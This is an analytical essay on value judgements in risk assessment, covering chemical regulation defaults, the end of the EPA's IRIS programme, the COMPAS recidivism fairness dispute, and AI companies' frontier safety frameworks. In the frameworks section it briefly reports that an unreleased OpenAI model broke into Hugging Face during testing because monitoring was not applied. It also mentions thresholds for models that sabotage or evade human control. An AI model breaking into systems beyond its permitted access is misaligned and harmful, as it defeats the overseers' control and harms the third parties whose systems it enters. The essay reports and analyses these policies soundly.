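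A scientist may prefer the one-hit model for biological reasons, so a 90-fold gap does not prove that values decided which model to use. But an assessor may also choose it because it protects people better if it turns out to be wrong, which is the kind of reasoning Douglas describes. The National Research Council committee wrote that such choices mix fact, experience and personal values in ways that are hard to separate. A scientist may see the choice as technical, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious the law should be.

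### Default assumptions

The committee recommended making these choices in advance, in written guidelines that would be the same for all federal agencies. The guidelines would set out what assessors should assume when evidence is lacking, assumptions that regulators call defaults. One default might be to treat cancer risk as proportional to dose unless there is good evidence against this for the chemical in question.

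Setting a default still involves a value judgement, but the judgement is made earlier and more publicly. Companies and campaigners can argue about the rule once, instead of about every chemical, and can predict how an agency will treat the next chemical. Defaults also make it harder for assessors to choose cautious options for chemicals their agency wants to regulate and lenient options for the rest, which the committee worried might happen. An agency that always uses the same option may be too cautious or too lenient overall, but it can't adjust the science to fit each decision.

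It is hard for an agency to know when to depart from a default. If it does so too easily, the default no longer constrains anyone, but if it never does, it ignores good evidence. When the Food and Drug Administration assessed the sweetener saccharin, it assumed that risk was proportional to dose and that people were as susceptible as rats. *Sweet Truth* (1984), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the accumulating data showed estimates made this way to be too high by many orders of magnitude.

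### Arguments for and against the division

The Red Book's division helps readers see what a disagreement is about. The committee wanted every agency to publish a written assessment explaining its choice of inference options, and to have independent scientists review the important assessments. A reader could then see whether an agency had restricted a chemical because it thought the risk was high or because it would tolerate very little risk. The division also gives assessors grounds to resist a superior who wants a lower risk estimate because regulation would be expensive. And it leaves decisions about acceptable risk to officials who answer to elected politicians, which was Betz's reason for keeping scientists' values out of their findings.

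Critics of the agencies wanted to go further and give the assessments to a separate body, and an industry group had proposed a central science panel. The committee rejected this because it found no clear evidence that one arrangement worked better than another, and it expected a separate body to be slower to give regulators what they needed. Moving the assessors also would not produce new data, and the lack of data was the main problem.

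A separate body would also have to choose inference options. Douglas's objection to Jeffrey applies here too, because officials who received only the final number would not see those choices. If the result were labelled "science", the judgements behind it could escape the scrutiny that an openly political decision would get. D. Warner North, who sat on the committee, later described risk assessment, in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), as a bridge between science and policy, which suggests that the boundary between them is less sharp.

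Two later reports from the same institution kept the division but revised it. *Understanding Risk* (1996) objected to treating the last of the four steps as a summary that experts write for officials once the analysis is over. Experts who work alone may overlook harms that worry the people affected, for example by estimating only how many cancers a plant will cause when its neighbours are also worried about asthma. The report proposed alternating analysis and discussion from the start, with the people affected helping to decide which harms to study.

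The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) placed the four steps inside a longer process. Officials, scientists and others first agree on the problem and list the possible responses, and the assessors then estimate how each response would change the risk. An agency is then less likely to spend years refining a number that would not affect its decision. The report kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management, and insisted that officials' preferences must not improperly influence the estimates. It also drew attention to unwritten defaults. For example, agencies often treated a chemical without data as though it posed no risk.

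Both reports let officials and the public help choose the questions a risk assessment addresses, while trying to prevent them from dictating its findings. This is a more realistic aim than completely separating science from policy, although officials and the public can also use their influence to keep inconvenient questions out of the assessment.

### The end of the central programme in 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had separated science from policy further than the Red Book recommended. Its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which dates from 1985, came to do the first two steps for much of the agency, while the offices that write rules on air, water and waste did most of the rest. The EPA kept IRIS apart from those offices to protect the programme's science from industry, according to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), a reprint of an investigation by the news organisation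 ProPublica.

In April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi, ended this arrangement in a memo to staff, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi 2026). He argued that the first two steps often require "science policy judgments", such as which dose-response curve to use and which population to worry about most. The Red Book had made the same point. Fotouhi concluded that the offices that write the rules should make these judgements, each under its own laws. Some offices, including the pesticides office, already did.

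Fotouhi also objects in the memo that IRIS made cautious assumptions at every step. The effects of such assumptions multiply, so five that each double the estimated risk together make it 32 times higher. His main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals' suppliers use to sterilise equipment. Two choices, the dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit instead of a best estimate, made the IRIS value up to five times stricter. Fotouhi presents this as evidence that the gas is five times safer than IRIS had said. That follows only if the less cautious choices are correct, and an upper limit is supposed to be higher than the best estimate. Fotouhi also cites critics who point out that the human body naturally contains at least 10,000 times the level that IRIS considered safe. This objection is stronger because it concerns evidence about the chemical and not only how cautious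 to be.

Opponents think the change will let policy determine the science. The Environmental Defense Fund's *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* objects to removing the barrier between the two. Salon notes that Fotouhi used to represent companies accused of pollution, including one that used ethylene oxide. The EPA replied that Fotouhi had met all ethics obligations and that any change to a standard would still involve public participation. ProPublica reported that the agency had already moved most of the programme's scientists to other jobs over the previous year.

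The Red Book committee was content for regulators to assess risks, so the new arrangement does not in itself go against the Red Book. But the committee also wanted common guidelines, and the memo includes a promise of coordination between offices but no new common rule for these choices. In *Adios, IRIS*, Goldhaber expects the offices to gain flexibility but warns that the EPA may bring back the inconsistency that IRIS was meant to prevent.

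The old assessments remain online, but the EPA now warns on its *Integrated Risk Information System* (IRIS) page that they cover only two of the four steps and are not necessarily suitable as legal limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), states and tribes can keep their IRIS-based standards or develop their own toxicity values. Two states could therefore end up with different values for the same chemical, even if they started from the same animal studies.

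## COMPAS and the choice between measures of error

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 its critics and its developer drew opposite conclusions from the same table of results about whether it was biased against black people. Assessors of chemicals have to choose between dose-response curves because nobody can measure what a very small dose does, but the dispute over COMPAS did not depend on missing data of that kind.

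COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A company called Northpointe developed the program, which calculates its scores from 137 questions answered either by defendants or from their criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the investigation that started the dispute, reported that Northpointe named some of the factors, such as education and employment, but kept the calculation secret.

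### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica made a public records request for the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to hold people in jail before trial, so the reporters kept only the scores from that stage. They then searched court and jail records for new arrests.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the choices they made. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe's own guide said the score predicted new offences over that period. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. It had two years of records for 7,214 people, including these 6,150:

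| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica found that among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a medium or high score (the false-positive rate). Among people with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score (the false-negative rate). The program's mistakes therefore tended to make black defendants look more dangerous than they turned out to be, and white defendants less dangerous.

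Northpointe calculated the share of people with medium or high scores who were arrested again. This share, called the positive predictive value, was 63% for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). When it is the same for each group, statisticians call this predictive parity. ProPublica's December 2016 follow-up, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reports Northpointe's position that it had designed COMPAS to achieve this, and that a test that is right equally often for every group cannot be biased.

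Both sides did their sums correctly. They divided the same counts by different totals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates. An outsider could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. Correcting the mistake doesn't undermine ProPublica's complaint about unequal errors, nor does it show which measure is the right test of bias.

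### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by a formula. It uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
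- FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false-positive rate:

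FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 180 of them and 120 of the other 700, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

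In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differ, any program with equal positive predictive values must have unequal false-positive rates, unequal false-negative rates or both. The formula does not determine the size of the gap. If white defendants had had the same base rate as black defendants, with their own positive predictive value and false-negative rate unchanged, their false-positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 23%. The actual rate for black defendants was 45%, so the difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap in false-positive rates but not all of it.

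Chouldechova describes three ways to adjust a program. The first two keep the predictive values equal but equalise only one error rate. Bringing the false-positive rate for black defendants down to the rate for white defendants this way would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. The third way equalises both error rates and lets the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cut-off score for each group. According to ProPublica, Chouldechova tried this kind of adjustment on the Broward data. The predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. But with separate cut-offs, two people with the same score can get different labels because of their race.

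Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give probabilities instead of labels. They set three conditions:

1. **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend.
2. **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
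3. **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

A set of scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate. The theorem holds no matter how someone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

The proof means that no program can meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness while base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. It does not show which standard was right. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation between them, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

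### Whether each decision has a correct measure

Showing that one measure is correct for the decision at hand could settle the matter, and there is a good argument for calibration in the case of risk scores. If a score of 7 means a 60% risk for one group and a 45% risk for another, the score misleads the judge, who then has a reason to take race into account. Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to report probabilities, would presumably regard a miscalibrated score as a false report.

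Defenders of COMPAS can add that false-positive rates depend on who is in a group as well as on how the program treats each person. Suppose the program flags everyone with a 60% risk of reoffending. Four in ten of them will not reoffend and so count as false positives. A group with more such people will usually have a higher false-positive rate, even if every score is accurate. The computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly argue that more black defendants have high COMPAS scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which predict reoffending.

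But calibration alone does not make a program fair. A program could give every black defendant in Broward County a score of 51% and every white defendant a score of 39%, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group. With a cut-off at 50%, it would flag every black defendant and no white defendants, which almost nobody would call fair.

The argument for equal error rates is that two defendants who would not reoffend are alike in the respect the court cares about, so the court should not treat one more harshly. Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal error rates under a simple sentencing rule, in which a high score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If a high score meant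 a year in jail and a low score meant none, then on ProPublica's figures black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap in false positives. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants.

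The purpose of a score narrows the choice of measure. Statistical parity requires the program to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova sets it aside because it is hard to justify for predicting crime, although it may suit hiring or university admissions. If a high score leads to extra support instead of jail, people the program wrongly fails to flag may have a stronger complaint than people it wrongly flags.

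But a court that knows the purpose must still decide how to weigh a defendant's interest in freedom against the public's interest in safety. Chouldechova cites estimates that in some settings missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the method used earlier for releasing a model, a court that accepted the ratio of 2.6 should flag anyone whose risk is above 28%. At a ratio of 15, it should flag anyone above about 6%. In ProPublica's data, 31% of the people with low scores had a new arrest, so even allowing for the inflated reoffending rate, the higher ratio would lead the court to flag the average defendant whom COMPAS rated low risk. Philosophers would call this a case of inductive risk, with the added difficulty that the two kinds of error harm different people.

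The choice of measure can also change whether a model appears biased, and against whom. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and tested whether the differences between racial groups could be due to chance. The models showed statistically significant bias against black people under several definitions of fairness, but no bias, or bias against white people, under others. A court can use significance tests to judge whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but not to decide which of these results should concern it.

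*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes alternative measures that are based on theories of justice and don't require equality. One, following a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, judges a program by how well it serves the worst-off group. Someone who holds that view might accept unequal error rates if equalising them would leave everyone worse off.

### Who makes the choice

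Northpointe chose the measure for COMPAS when it designed the program. Broward County's officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores after either the original investigation or the mathematical papers. By continuing to use the product, the county had in effect adopted a private company's view of fairness as a public authority.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that such programs depend on values as much as human decisions do, because their designers make trade-offs that reflect values and can affect some people much more than others. This argument concerns how the designers choose the rule. The program still has a kind of procedural objectivity that a tired or prejudiced judge may lack, because it applies the same rule to everyone.

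A legislature could choose the measure of error instead of leaving the choice to developers. If it required equal false-positive rates, for example, developers would then face the factual question of whether their program meets that requirement. The choice would still be a value judgement, but elected representatives would be making it, as Betz wanted. No program could meet a law that required both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ.

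So far the law has given little guidance. Corbett-Davies and three co-authors noted in The Washington Post (2016) that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had mentioned the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. They thought the dispute centered on a "subtle ethical question", and the ruling let courts keep using the scores while people still disagreed about the answer.

European anti-discrimination law has a similar gap. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) finds that this law offers only a rough basis for assessing risk. Judges usually apply it after the event, by weighing the aims and alternatives in a particular case, which is hard to turn into a general standard for developers to meet beforehand. Fairness measures also rest on very different ideas of justice, an example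 of what Orwat and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Some ideas of justice would rule out statistical prediction about individuals altogether. In a case about automated credit decisions, a Finnish tribunal objected to judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. The same objection would apply to COMPAS whichever error rates it equalised.

If the law doesn't choose, developers might at least ask the people affected. In *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders chose fairness measures for an AI system. They most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 selections), which requires that a person would have got the same result if they had belonged to a different group. Custom measures came next with 28 selections, followed by equal opportunity with 20, which requires the program to recognise the same share of deserving people in each group. AI experts, by contrast,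 often choose measures that compare whole groups, partly because these are easier to put into practice. This contrast suggests that developers who follow their usual practice may not be choosing what other people would want, although a measure's popularity doesn't prove that it is right.

Several guides now offer decision diagrams to help developers choose a definition of fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reviews them and concludes that the choice has to balance the interests of those involved, human values, people's sense of what is fair, and the law. It also warns that developers who have chosen a definition still have to decide how to measure departures from it, and that even whether they use a difference or a ratio may matter.

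After critics complained that its cut-off was too low, ProPublica repeated its analysis counting only scores of 8 or more as high risk. The false-positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This reduced the difference between the groups from 21 percentage points to 11, but the rate for black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to about three times. A company could truthfully cite the smaller difference as progress, and a critic could truthfully cite the larger ratio as evidence that the disparity had grown.

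### Whether the conflict can shrink

Kleinberg and colleagues' two exceptions suggest that the conflict should ease as predictions improve. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out by how much. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For these, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the imbalance in their scores always equals

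MSE × [P(*G* | reoffends) − P(*G* | does not reoffend)]

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). The term in brackets is the difference between group *G*'s share of reoffenders and its share of non-reoffenders. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget". Among the black and white defendants in ProPublica's table, black people make up 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without, a difference of about 12 percentage points. With an MSE of 0.2, the budget would be about 0.023, and halving the MSE would halve it.

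So a more accurate program leaves less unfairness to distribute, and engineers can improve accuracy without first agreeing about justice. Elzayn and Goldin's experiments also showed that many techniques for making programs fairer mostly exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Techniques that made predictions less accurate tended to increase total unfairness. But unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out in the formula, so a small total can hide large problems for particular people.

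Programs can also often come close to meeting several measures at once if small violations are acceptable, according to a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues that Elzayn and Goldin cite. In the example of the two groups of 1,000, suppose that the FNR stays at 0.4 but the PPV becomes 0.65 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The false-positive rates are then 32% and 21%, so the gap falls from 23 points to 11. Whether a real program could reach those values depends on its data, and someone would have to decide that a 10-point gap in PPV is small enough to tolerate.

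Accuracy is also hard to measure, because the COMPAS data record new arrests rather than new crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI statistics then available. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 30% and 20%, and a program trained to predict arrests would reproduce that difference even though both groups reoffend equally often.

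Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) build on this point in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that critics of fairness constraints measure accuracy against biased arrest records when they say that the constraints make predictions less accurate and so lead courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. They analysed the COMPAS data with methods designed to separate causes from correlations, and concluded that the data contain racial bias and that common prediction models make it worse. Correcting for the bias might therefore bring predictions closer to people's real behaviour, and they argue that it can improve the prediction of violent crime.

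If Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right, part of the supposed trade-off between fairness and safety comes from using the wrong target. This is a strong objection to treating accuracy at predicting arrests as a neutral standard. It is harder to establish how much of the difference between groups would remain with a better target because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. Correcting the arrest figures requires assumptions about the crimes that police did not solve. These assumptions are factual, but nobody can check them fully, and errors in them can harm either defendants or victims, depending on the direction of the error.

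Courts can also change what happens after a high score. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal courts use to help reduce reoffending by people under supervision. A high score there may bring something closer to a benefit than a penalty. Using COMPAS in the same way would not change its error rates, but a false alarm would cost the public some money instead of putting a defendant in jail.

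## How AI companies set their own limits on acceptable risk

Northpointe chose a measure of fairness for one product, but the companies that build the most capable AI models write the rules for deciding whether any of their models is too dangerous to release. They publish these rules in safety policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies cover catastrophes, and the companies handle everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, separately.

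### How the policies work

A company first selects a few dangers, such as biological weapons. For each one, it describes a capability threshold and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. It then tests its models, and senior staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI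 announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach a Critical threshold, which was for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind;
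- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and models that might evade human control.

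These thresholds describe what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. If 1,000 people a year tried to make a weapon with a model's help, safeguards stopped 99% of them, and one in 100 of the rest succeeded, there would be one attack every ten years on average. If the safeguards stopped 99.9%, there would be one every hundred years. Tests can help estimate these figures, but OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify what rate of attacks would be low enough.

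Company executives decide how much risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

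OpenAI's policy is about to change. The company decided in August 2026 that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not run its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general weakness of capability thresholds, since a company that underestimates a model will also give it too few safeguards.

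### Choosing which risks to assess

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the relevant ability.
3. **Severe:** the harm could involve the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
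5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Each criterion is defensible, but several contain value judgements. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes both human casualties and economic damage. On the lowest reading of its thresholds, 2,000 casualties count the same as $200 billion in damage, or $100 million per person. OpenAI probably did not intend this as an exchange rate, but any definition that covers both kinds of harm implies a rate of some kind.

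The fifth criterion makes it hard for gradual harms to qualify. If chatbots slowly weakened people's friendships or their ability to think for themselves, no single moment would count as the catastrophe, and people could argue for years about whether the harm was reversible. The second criterion excludes dangers that nobody has a good test for, however serious they may be. Companies have a practical reason to exclude them, because a company can't promise to act at a threshold it can't detect.

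Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for threats that organisations neglect because they are hard to quantify and nobody is responsible for them. He treats risk as a threat to anything people value, including their dignity or sense of identity as well as their lives and money. If he is right, the safety policies leave out a great deal, and a company could follow its own policy fully while its products did serious damage that the policy doesn't cover.

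Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared OpenAI's framework with a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT and found that it calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks. OpenAI can reply that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it deals with lesser harms in other ways. That division is reasonable as long as nobody takes a good result under the framework to mean that a model is safe in general.

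The companies also disagree about which catastrophic risks deserve a threshold, although they had access to much the same published research. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had become voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, says that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but that the ability is too poorly understood to include. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation four months later.

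Companies also set different limits for cyberattacks. OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reaches its Critical cyber threshold, whereas Anthropic's 2026 list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic can still assess that danger in other documents, but similar abilities in the two companies' models would have different consequences under their policies.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

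Most thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic has tried to define its threshold for the automation of AI research more exactly, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring all the other dangers sooner.

A company would meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration was likely. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the company would need to achieve about that much in one year.

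The definition still required choices. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools brought it back up to ninefold. The company would then be making two years' progress in one compared with working without AI, but it would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might be continuing rather than accelerating. That makes sense if the danger is runaway progress, but someone more worried about people losing track of research done by machines might want it to count. Anthropic conceded in the same update that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

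A month later, Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted version of the report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the figures in that version that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

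A model does not go from safe to dangerous between 1.97 and 2. A precise threshold makes it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but where the company sets it is partly a matter of convenience. In this case, people still disagreed despite the numerical threshold, because they could interpret the evidence in more than one way.

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this, and Zinner gives a good reason for it: by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind them has already happened. But outsiders can't properly check the determination, because some of Anthropic's forecasts are not public.

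### From a ceiling on risk to a comparison with benefits

Anthropic has also changed the question it asks about acceptable risk. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If it could not put the required safeguards in place, it would have to reduce the risk to that level another way or hold the model back.

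Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

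Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 policies differ most clearly on AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing such a model. The 2026 version makes protection against state-backed thieves a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. These measures are substantial, but the company could complete all of them without reaching the level of security it previously required.

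Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may achieve little. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if they had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

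The argument is valid if its factual assumptions hold. Its weakness is that any company can make it. Each developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and if they all continue for that reason, they create the race they fear. A pause by a leading company might also do more than the argument assumes, because rivals would have less reason to hurry and governments more reason to act. How other companies and governments would respond is a factual question, but a very hard one, and the company answering it stands to lose a lot of money if the answer implies that it should stop.

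Weighing benefits also changes how much risk the company may accept. In the earlier example, an assessor who thought releasing a dangerous model would be 999 times as bad as withholding a safe one had a limit of 0.1%. If that assessor then decided the model was ten times as beneficial as it had seemed, the limit would rise to about 1%, whereas a fixed ceiling would stay at 0.1%.

Anthropic's old ceiling was never a number, however. The company wrote in 2025 that it had weighed the risks and benefits of AI development when it set the required safeguards, and that it believed those safeguards were achievable. So it had judged the benefits in advance and for all models, much as the Red Book committee wanted regulators to set default assumptions in advance. It now makes that judgement again in each report. This is more open, since readers can see the reasoning and disagree with it, but it also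 gives the company more freedom to reach the answer it wants when it has a valuable model ready to sell.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange about this in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the new policy among reasons to distrust it, on the grounds that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos and blocking many biology questions. thezvi agrees that these actions were expensive. They are good evidence about what Anthropic's present leaders care about, but they don't replace a rule that would bind those leaders, or their successors, when caution became more expensive still.

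A month later, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. This supports Anthropic's claim that it remains willing to pause without a binding commitment. It also shows how much depends on the company's discretion, because Anthropic alone decided whether to delay and for how long.

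Amodei does not think companies should keep this power. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed laws under which government agencies or licensed outsiders would test new models, and regulators could block any whose risks they judged unacceptable. The company that profits from a model would then no longer make the final decision on whether its risks are acceptable.

### Marginal risk

Companies look at what a model adds to a baseline because a model that only gives criminals what they can already get elsewhere does little harm, even if its abilities sound alarming. But the result depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

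Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and that every company follows the rule that a new model may raise the current risk by no more than a tenth. If each release adds the full tenth, the risk is 1.1% after the first release, 1.21% after the second and almost 11% after the 25th, even though every company has told the truth about its own small contribution. If the companies had instead agreed never to let the total risk exceed twice the original 1%, they would have had to stop after the seventh release, because the eighth would take it to about 2.1%.

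The baseline can also hide responsibility when companies release similar models at the same time. Suppose the risk is 1% with neither of two models on the market, 5% with either one alone, and 5.1% with both. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the two models together have added 4.1 points.

For some thresholds, the companies use fixed baselines, which prevent this kind of drift. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares the help a model gives in inventing new weapons to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. But both companies' policies let them consider what competitors have done when they decide on safeguards.

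OpenAI states that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, it must first check rigorously that the risks really have changed, and tell the public that it is adjusting its requirements. It must also conclude that the change adds no meaningful amount to the total risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. Fortune reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

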